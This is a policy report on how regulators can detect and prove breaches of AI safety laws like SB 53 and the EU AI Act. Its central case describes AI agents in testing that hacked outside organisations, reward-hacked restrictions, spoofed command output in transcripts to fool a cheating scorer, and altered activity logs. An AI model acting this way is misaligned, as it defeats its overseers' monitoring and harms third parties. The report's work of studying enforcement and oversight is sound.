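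Financial rewards can encourage employees to report violations. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. In the same study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where they can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, compared with 14% in other industries. SB 53 lets employees who win a retaliation case recover their lawyers' fees but provides no rewards. Even a 30% share of its maximum penalty would be $300,000, which is less than many researchers at these companies earn in a year.

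Whistleblower laws do little about failures that nobody recognises as wrongdoing. The OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in May could have passed this on as an ordinary technical problem without anyone suppressing a complaint.

### Victims and journalists

Hugging Face was unusually well placed to detect the attack, which a smaller business might never have noticed. It employs AI and security specialists, and it used its own AI agents to reconstruct the intrusion within hours. Safety filters on the commercial models it first tried blocked the attack data, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

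The victim's evidence was also incomplete. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. METR, which could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes. It is even harder for a victim to get evidence of what a developer knew or intended.

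Journalists uncovered more. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that the technology chief of Modal, a cloud computing company, confirmed on 28 July that the agents had also broken into a customer's application. Mission Local describes a later Reuters report that linked OpenAI to another incident, which the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. When the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, they also based their account partly on stories from Reuters and the BBC.

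Most breaches of AI safety rules have no immediate victim. If a developer skips a biological-weapons test or protects its model weights poorly, there may be no harm to others until someone exploits the failure, perhaps years later. When there is a victim, a developer can offer compensation in return for silence, and a malicious developer can hide its identity. OpenAI's agents left the address of an OpenAI server in their victim's records, which a careful attacker would try to avoid.

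### Outside evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught a problem like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research is an evaluator and stands to gain from wider access, but the timeline supports its point. The unreleased research model that did most of the hacking was never intended for the public.

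An embedded assessment puts evaluators inside the company, with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first one to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about.

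After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. They received more than 1,000 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote. But OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May. It also excluded its own investigation and planned fixes. The researchers could therefore explain the agents' behaviour in detail but could not assess whether OpenAI had responded properly to what its staff knew.

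The agents had found a way to make the transcripts show a different command from the one they actually ran. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An evaluator or regulator who relies on logs may have to check whether the model has altered them.

OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's findings. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also worried that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. Government inspectors don't depend on invitations, so they don't have this reason to be tactful.

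Both companies have since given evaluators longer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work at Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether its findings depend on the missing material.

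The team used that right in its first assessment, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that the information could help other AI developers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing from it, but the reviewers had seen only an internal report. A company may want to withhold more when an evaluator sees more, so readers may get the conclusions without the evidence.

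On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, as it describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

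OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but also concludes that the programme falls short of the pledge.

These arrangements can miss violations because the assessors mostly study whether models are dangerous, and a company can break its framework without making a model any more dangerous. This is a bigger weakness than redaction. An evasive developer could also keep the relevant team out of the assessment or wait until the assessors leave. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They want serious unresolved concerns to go to the company's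 board and, as the practice matures, to a government body. The yearly audits in Illinois will check compliance directly.

### Official inspection

An inspector with legal powers can look, uninvited, for breaches that nobody has reported. None of the three state laws sets up routine inspections of AI developers. The AI Office can demand access to a model and test it, but testing a model reveals little about whether the company followed its own procedures.

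Other industries accept far more intrusion. Charnock and colleagues point to on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The US nuclear regulation they cite requires power plants to give federal inspectors free office space, and forbids staff from warning colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The ban on warnings makes it harder to hide violations just before an inspection, which is the simplest way to defeat one. An AI developer could still move sensitive work to another site or a contractor, or train a model to behave differently when it recognises a test.

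Permanent inspection of AI developers would not take many people. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. If California placed six inspectors in each, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, it would need 30 to 48 inspectors. Finding people with the right skills would be harder, since the same companies are trying to hire them. New York City officials reviewed 32 companies and missed nearly everything that New York State's auditors found.

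### How much goes undetected

Nobody knows what share of AI safety violations comes to light, because the laws are new and undetected cases leave no record. Research on corporate fraud offers a way to estimate the undetected share. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited the energy company Enron. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors in 2002, and those auditors had good reason to check its work. Investors and journalists were suspicious too. Frauds that had begun before the switch were therefore more likely to come out at these companies than at others.

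Suppose a share *f* of companies commits fraud, and the chance of detection is *d* in normal times and *D* under this extra scrutiny. The observed rates of detected fraud are then *f × d* at ordinary companies and *f × D* at Andersen's former clients. Dividing the first rate by the second cancels the unknown *f* and leaves *d/D*. Since *D* cannot exceed 1, the normal detection rate *d* cannot be higher than this ratio.

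The ratio was about one third, so at least two thirds of corporate frauds normally go undetected. From this, the researchers estimate that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any year (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%). The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. If they were more prone, the true detection rate would be higher than the estimate.

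AI safety violations could be easier or harder to detect than corporate fraud. The rules cover only a few companies, and journalists and researchers watch them closely. But listed companies must publish audited accounts, and investors can make money by exposing fraud. AI developers have no comparable accounts of their safety work, and few outsiders profit from finding a skipped test. Probably less than a third of breaches that harm nobody are detected.

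If someone detects a third of violations and each of the other four steps succeeds 70% of the time, about 8% of violations end in a sanction. If the authority finds only 1 violation in 17, as New York City did in the Comptroller's sample, that share falls to 1.4%.

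## Getting evidence from a developer that resists

An employee's tip that a company skipped a biological-weapons test can start an investigation but is rarely enough to win a case. The authority has to show what the company promised, what it did and sometimes what its staff knew. Most records of this are on the company's computers, and an evasive developer won't hand them over willingly.

### What a case needs

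| Evidence | What it can show about conduct | What it can show about knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Dated versions of the safety framework | What the company had promised on the day in question | Whether it weakened a promise shortly before breaking it |
| Training logs | How much computation a model took and which behaviour the training rewarded | Whether anyone reviewed the results that revealed a problem |
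| Access and alert logs | Who or what used a system, and when | Who received a warning, and when |
| Test results | Which tests the company ran, and on which version of the model | Whether it had the results before release |
| Internal messages | Who decided to skip a test or continue a run | What people had been told and what reasons they gave |
| The model itself | Whether it can do what the company denied it could | Little, unless staff had run the same test earlier |

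In the skipped-test case, the authority would need the version of the framework that applied on the release date, to show that the company had promised the full set of tests. It would also need the test records, to show that the company ran only a third of them. Those documents might be enough to prove that the company broke its framework. To prove that it did so knowingly, the authority would probably need something like a message in which a manager approved the release despite the missing tests.

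Training logs can reveal causes an outsider would be unlikely to guess. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer and was rewarded.

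A log like this does not prove that anyone at the company knew. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. If only an AI monitor registered a problem, there may be no human witness to question. The late-June alert is better evidence of what staff knew, because OpenAI's on-call staff looked into it and advised that the test need not stop.

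A company's public account is evidence too, since American courts generally let one side use the other's statements against it. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI acknowledges that an internal prototype mainly drove the attack. It also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But the company chooses what to include. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents. The prompt would help show what the staff had asked the agents to do.

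### How records go missing

A developer may have no record to hand over, because a manager gave an instruction in person or nobody ran a test. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of documents they publish, but imposes no general duty to keep training logs or internal messages.

Other records disappear automatically. When Epic Games sued Google over its app store, the judge found that Google had let employees' chats vanish after 24 hours despite its duty to preserve evidence. The judge told the jury in 2023 that it could infer the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and Epic won.

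A company generally has to preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Park reports in *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI* that the state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in early August warned it not to destroy evidence. After such a letter, a company can't easily claim that it didn't expect a lawsuit.

Logs of AI agents may also have gaps that no employee intended. Most of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research received were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' virtual computers had been reset. The investigators estimate they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board between 7 and 13 July. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated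 the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. In an enforcement case, investigators could need those times to establish whether a warning came before or after a decision.

The agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts because they believed an automated scorer would read them and fail the agents for cheating. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL" and then pauses, but the output comes back immediately and reads "SPOOFTEST". All the falsifications that METR and Redwood found were easy to spot.

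Agents also changed some activity logs after the event, though the investigators saw no sign that the agents had altered the source of the transcripts. It is a little less certain that the message board is unaltered, because agents already had administrator rights over the computers it ran on when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR considers it unlikely that the agents materially altered the board but cannot rule it out.

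A developer could use findings like these to argue that its own logs do not prove what its agents did. An authority can respond by comparing the logs with records that the agents could not reach, such as a victim's server logs. It should also ask for copies of the logs early, before a system overwrites its data or an agent gains access to more of the company's network.

### Subpoenas in California

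SB 53 creates no investigative powers, so California's Attorney General relies on the general power of state departments to issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. The office can use this power before it files a lawsuit. If the company resists, the process has four steps:

1. The office serves a subpoena that lists what it wants and sets a deadline.
2. The company objects, for example because the request is too broad, or hands over only part of the material. The two sides usually negotiate.
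3. The office asks a court to order compliance. The judge considers whether the office has authority to investigate the matter, whether the request is specific enough and whether the material is reasonably relevant. The office does not have to prove a violation.
4. If the company disobeys the order, the judge can punish it for contempt of court.

Stalling costs a developer little more than legal fees until a judge orders it to comply. SB 53 has no penalty for resisting a subpoena. Lying is riskier, because a false answer about catastrophic risk could breach the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements. Deliberately destroying evidence can be a crime.

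A subpoena also leaves the search to the company, whose lawyers decide which files match the request and can withhold confidential legal advice. Existing logs do not become confidential because a lawyer has read them, but an internal investigation that lawyers ran may be largely protected. Police with a search warrant could seize computers before anyone deletes evidence. However, a warrant normally requires probable cause to believe that someone has committed a crime, and the penalties in SB 53 are civil.

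States without an AI safety law can subpoena developers under consumer law. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) is addressed to OpenAI's general counsel as part of an investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can demand evidence from a company, and the Commission can fine the company for ignoring the demand, without first asking a court. Christoph (2026) sets out the sequence in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the office can demand technical documentation, model reports and other information. If that information is not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. The office can require access through the model's API or by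 other means, including access to source code. Article 93 lets it require changes or, in extreme cases, a recall. The Commission can also accept a provider's promises, make them legally binding and close the matter.

Obstruction is a violation in its own right. Refusing information or access, or giving a misleading answer, carries the same maximum fine as a safety breach. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph calculates that 3% of worldwide turnover would exceed €9 billion. (Christoph's article gives a lower cap of 1% for refusals, but Article 101 of the Act applies the 3% cap to these as well.)

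This makes refusal much easier to punish than a safety breach. The Commission only needs to prove that it made a valid request and the provider failed to comply, not that a model was dangerous. A misleading answer is harder to prove, because officials need contradicting evidence from another source, such as an employee or a victim's logs. The three articles also include no power to search a company's offices, so the AI Office, like an attorney general with a subpoena, depends on the company to find the right files.

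A draft EU procedure may make long investigations easier. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Under the draft, any of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Companies under investigation could see the Commission's case file only through outside advisers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 providers and covered safety and copyright, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. The office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had hacked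 outside organisations. It had judged the documents they supplied voluntarily to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). There appears to be no public record of the office testing a model under Article 92 or of the Commission fining a provider.

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is "not sufficient". The Commission has since taken a sharper tone in public, with its spokesman Thomas Regnier telling reporters on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

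Dialogue makes sense with a negligent developer, whose engineers may explain more in a meeting than its lawyers would in writing, but an evasive developer can use the same meetings to stall. The fine for misleading answers also appears to cover only replies to formal requests, so officials who suspect evasion have good reason to send a formal request early.

### California's investigation of OpenAI

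California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and announced it the next day (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena.

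The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of having "thwarted" the state's investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the state had received no internal messages, training logs or unpublished test results. SB 53 lets a developer redact what it publishes, but that permission does not cover answers to a subpoena.

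The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

This gap does not prove that OpenAI broke a reporting rule. SB 53 does not require developers to publish incidents, and few of these incidents are likely to meet its narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The two figures may also measure different things. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September that it had sent notices about misbehaving models to 100 outside organisations. The state knows about the 80 incidents because OpenAI told it, but the number alone is weak evidence.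 To build a case, the state would need to know when each incident happened, which safeguards failed and who knew about it.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports on the attack and promised to keep working "constructively" with the Attorney General's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The remarks Boone quotes do not explain what OpenAI gave the state or why. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

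There appears to be no public record of California asking a judge to enforce the subpoena before it sued. Suing may get more evidence anyway. The state can base its complaint on what it believes to be true, and the case then moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. If a company disobeys a discovery order, a California judge can treat disputed facts as proved or, in extreme cases, decide the case against it. But discovery can take years, and OpenAI can first ask the judge to dismiss the case.

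### The limits of the METR and Redwood inquiry

METR and Redwood Research, whose staff worked at OpenAI as invited guests, wrote the main independent report. OpenAI restricted the dates, reserved the right to redact and agreed to only seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

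The agreement left out much of what an enforcement case would need. METR and Redwood did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated other systems or how the behaviour arose in training. They also did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, which became a central issue once OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents. They saw OpenAI's report only after publication and did not check its claims.

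They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each dataset. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted gaps, OpenAI provided a second set of 1,196, which covered nearly every agent that had used the main message board. The second set substantially changed their understanding. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was the name of a project phase, but it was part of an agent's name.

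The investigators could not run the model that had done most of the hacking. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. This preserves the model as evidence, but outsiders cannot test whether it would attack again under similar conditions.

Evaluators, security contractors and victims often hold copies of important evidence and may have less reason than the developer to resist handing it over. A confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse them from obeying a subpoena. For example, METR gave OpenAI a private report containing more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. An attorney general could demand the private report from either OpenAI or METR.

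Helping outsiders informally is riskier for employees than answering a formal demand. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees accused of sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Duball. One of them confirmed having been the company's contact for METR and Redwood during the inquiry. OpenAI's spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to give an outsider a document that nobody has formally demanded.

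### Trade secrets and free speech

Developers can also argue that the Constitution protects them from having to disclose information. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, made this argument in a federal lawsuit against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj analysed the case in January 2026 in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

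xAI's first argument is that details of its training data are trade secrets, and that forcing it to publish them takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. The law also covers models released before it passed, when a developer might reasonably have expected confidentiality. But the argument works only if the law really requires valuable secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic have published very general summaries, and if the Attorney General accepts those, xAI would have to explain why its own summary would reveal more.

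The company also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. The Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer* generally allows the government to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. xAI wants the courts to confine that precedent to misleading advertising, or at least to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj thinks both claims face significant hurdles but warns that the First Amendment claim, if it succeeded, could also threaten SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. If those laws fell, enforcers would lose the published frameworks and model reports they compare a developer's conduct against.

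Neither argument is as strong against a subpoena. A developer can give a trade secret to an investigator without making it public, and a judge can order the state to keep it confidential. Courts have also long required companies to produce existing records for lawful investigations. A trade-secret objection may still delay the handover while the two sides argue over who may see the material.

### Staff who can read the evidence

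If OpenAI gave California every transcript that METR and Redwood received, the state would have to find the relevant parts. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts are millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). Even if each transcript had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 32 years to read them all.

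METR and Redwood had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often uncritically accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. An authority would be unwise to rely on a defendant's model to analyse evidence against that defendant. It would need its own computing budget, a model from another developer and staff who could check the results.

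A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI says only about 35 people work on enforcement, roughly one for each provider that received a request in August. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Christoph, recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

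Less is known about California. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bonta announced plans in November 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers from Bonta's office, but there appears to be no public count of the technologists the office has hired.

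## Which violations can be proved under AI safety laws

An attorney general who has the logs and messages must still match them to the wording of the law. The penalty clause of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, punishes a large frontier developer for four acts:

- failing to publish or send a document that meets the Act's requirements;
- making a false or misleading statement that the Act forbids;
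- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own safety framework.

The clause does not mention intent or knowledge, so the state can win against a negligent developer without showing that anyone meant to break the rule. The developer's knowledge still matters for two violations. The period for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it, and the Act exempts false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

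### The violations ranked by difficulty

There appears to be no public record of a court ruling on any of these violations, so the ranking below is based on the Act's wording. It splits the first violation in two because it is much easier to prove that a document is missing than that it is inadequate. In every case, the state must also show that the company is a large frontier developer.

| Violation, easiest first | What the state must prove | Main obstacle |
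|---|---|---|
| Missing document | The Act required the document by a certain date, and the company did not publish or send it | For model reports, showing that the model exceeded the computing threshold |
| Inadequate document | The document omits something the Act requires | The Act requires little detail |
| Breach of the company's own framework | The framework required something at the time, and the company did not do it | Vague promises, and records that only the company holds |
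| False or misleading statement | The company made a statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, and the statement was false or misleading in a way that mattered | The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Unreported incident | An event met every part of the definition, and the company discovered it but did not report it within 15 days | The narrow definition |

Anyone can check whether a company's website has a safety framework. Some documents go only to the Office of Emergency Services, which can tell whether it has received them. But the Act requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that made no assessment could argue that it had nothing to send.

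Proving that a document contains too little is harder. A framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, and a company could meet that requirement by writing that it uses outside testers whenever it considers them useful. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis for legislators, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. The state has a clear case only if the company leaves out a topic altogether.

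A breach of the framework is easier to prove when the company made a specific promise. The company that ran only a third of its biological-weapons tests plainly broke its promise to run them all. If its framework had promised only "appropriate" testing, the state would have to prove that running a third of the tests was not appropriate, and the company could hire experts to testify otherwise.

A false statement is usually harder to prove than a breach of the framework. If a company says it followed its framework, the state has to show that it did not, which is enough to prove a breach. To prove a false statement, the state must also show that the falsehood was material, meaning important enough to matter, and overcome the good-faith exemption. SB 53 does not specify who has to prove the exemption. California courts usually put that burden on the party claiming an exception, so the company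 would probably have to show that it was both sincere and reasonable.

The rule on statements covers some conduct that the framework rule misses. If a company promises to run 30 tests, runs 30 and announces that it ran 100, it has kept its promise but lied about its safety work.

Whether a statement was reasonable can depend on when it was made. In its November complaint, the California Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI might have had good reason to believe this in April 2026. It had less reason after late May, when staff saw agents reaching the internet, and less still after the alert in June. To punish such a statement under SB 53, the state would also have to show that the statement concerned catastrophic risk, and a general claim about cybersecurity may not qualify.

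### Was the Hugging Face attack a critical safety incident?

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. There is no sign that the attack on Hugging Face killed or physically injured anyone, which rules out the categories for stolen or altered model weights and for loss of control.

Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes is also reportable. The agents arguably did two things on the Act's list by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading their developer's control. But nothing suggests that the attack did harm on the scale the Act's definition requires.

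The remaining category is deception. In July, soon after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, Arnold and Llerena examined whether the attack fit this category (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). They concluded that it might meet some parts of the definition, but was far less clearly a match for all of them.

**Deception.** The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to define, especially if it depends on what an AI agent intends. The agents might simply have used every available means to solve their tasks, and in July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.

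The evidence is stronger because METR and Redwood Research later found that agents had falsified transcripts to hide cheating from a scorer. OpenAI could argue that fooling a scorer is different from subverting "controls or monitoring". The state could reply that checking for cheating is a kind of monitoring, and that agents also altered activity logs afterwards.

The deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably meets this requirement because ExploitGym tested whether agents could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. OpenAI could respond that a hacking test with the safeguards switched off encourages agents to get around controls.

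SB 53's exclusion is narrower than Mission Local implies when it describes the Act as covering certain incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation". If the Act excluded everything that happens during an evaluation, a developer would never have to report a model's deception during a test, even if it was unexpected.

The deception must also have "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest requirement to satisfy. Better autonomous hacking can make a model more dangerous, but so can most improvements in AI. The attack did limited financial damage and was far from causing mass casualties.

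The state's best argument would be that the agents did things listed in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, and that about 700 of them joined in without anyone telling them to. But SB 53 does not specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. It could be the risk from the previous model, the company's earlier estimate or the risk before the incident. OpenAI could argue that the attack revealed an existing danger but did not increase it.

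The state would have to prove every part of the violation. Suppose, for illustration, that it had an 80% chance of proving deception, a 70% chance of proving the purpose of the test and a 30% chance of proving increased risk. If these chances were independent, its overall chance would be about 17%.

California officials decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later said that SB 53 was not intended to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

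Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their evidence of falsified transcripts. Snow's statement does not bind the Attorney General or a court, but a judge would probably hesitate to penalise OpenAI for not reporting something that the responsible agency considered unreportable. The front page of the state's November complaint cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53.

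New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, so a similar attack in 2027 would raise the same difficulties there. Even when an incident is reportable, the report may give officials little information. A report in California must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need to investigate before it can tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk, even though the report is meant to start that kind of investigation.

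### How amendments narrowed the law

Under an earlier draft of SB 53, OpenAI would have had a much weaker argument for not reporting. The changes below come from comparing the enacted law with the draft of 8 July 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets out that draft.

| Subject | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
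| Theft of model weights or tampering with them | Always reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Deception by a model | Reportable outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from one incident or course of conduct | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident |
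| False statements | No exemption | Exempt if reasonable and made in good faith |
| Safety framework | Must describe procedures "in specific detail" | Must describe how the company "approaches" each topic |

Under the July draft, the state would have needed to prove only deception and the purpose of the test, the two parts that Arnold and Llerena consider arguable. It would not have had to show that the attack increased catastrophic risk. The attack might also have counted as a loss of control that caused financial damage, if a court accepted Hugging Face's response costs as damage.

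The legislature strengthened the bill by halving the number of casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk and adding an explicit duty to "comply with" the framework. Without those words, the state would have had to argue that a company that ignored its framework had failed to "implement" it. But legislators dropped a July proposal for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have given the state regular evidence about whether companies kept their promises.

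The September committee analysis describes these changes as a response to opponents' concerns. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still objected that the September version could punish honest companies for paperwork errors, and that a developer might not know all the facts of an incident within 15 days. They also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, but the enacted law does not provide this.

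There is a good case for the good-faith exemption, because estimates of catastrophic risk are highly uncertain and a company that feared a penalty for every honest mistake would have reason to publish less. The case for the narrow incident list is weaker. A report takes little work and the developer can amend it later, so reporting a few harmless events does much less harm than missing an important one.

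### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that supported SB 53 in the legislature, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken its own framework. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released the week before (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

Altman had announced that this was OpenAI's first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal system for classifying dangerous abilities. According to the Midas Project, models at that level required extra safeguards to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards.

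OpenAI replied that its framework did not require the safeguards in this case. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. According to that report, the safeguards are needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI judged that the model lacked this ability.

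To win, the state would first have to show that the framework meant what the Midas Project claims. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous. A judge who disagreed might still read it against OpenAI, because courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. But courts are also reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule. OpenAI would have a weak claim of unfairness, since it wrote the rule, but a framework is not a contract and there is no precedent for how to read one.

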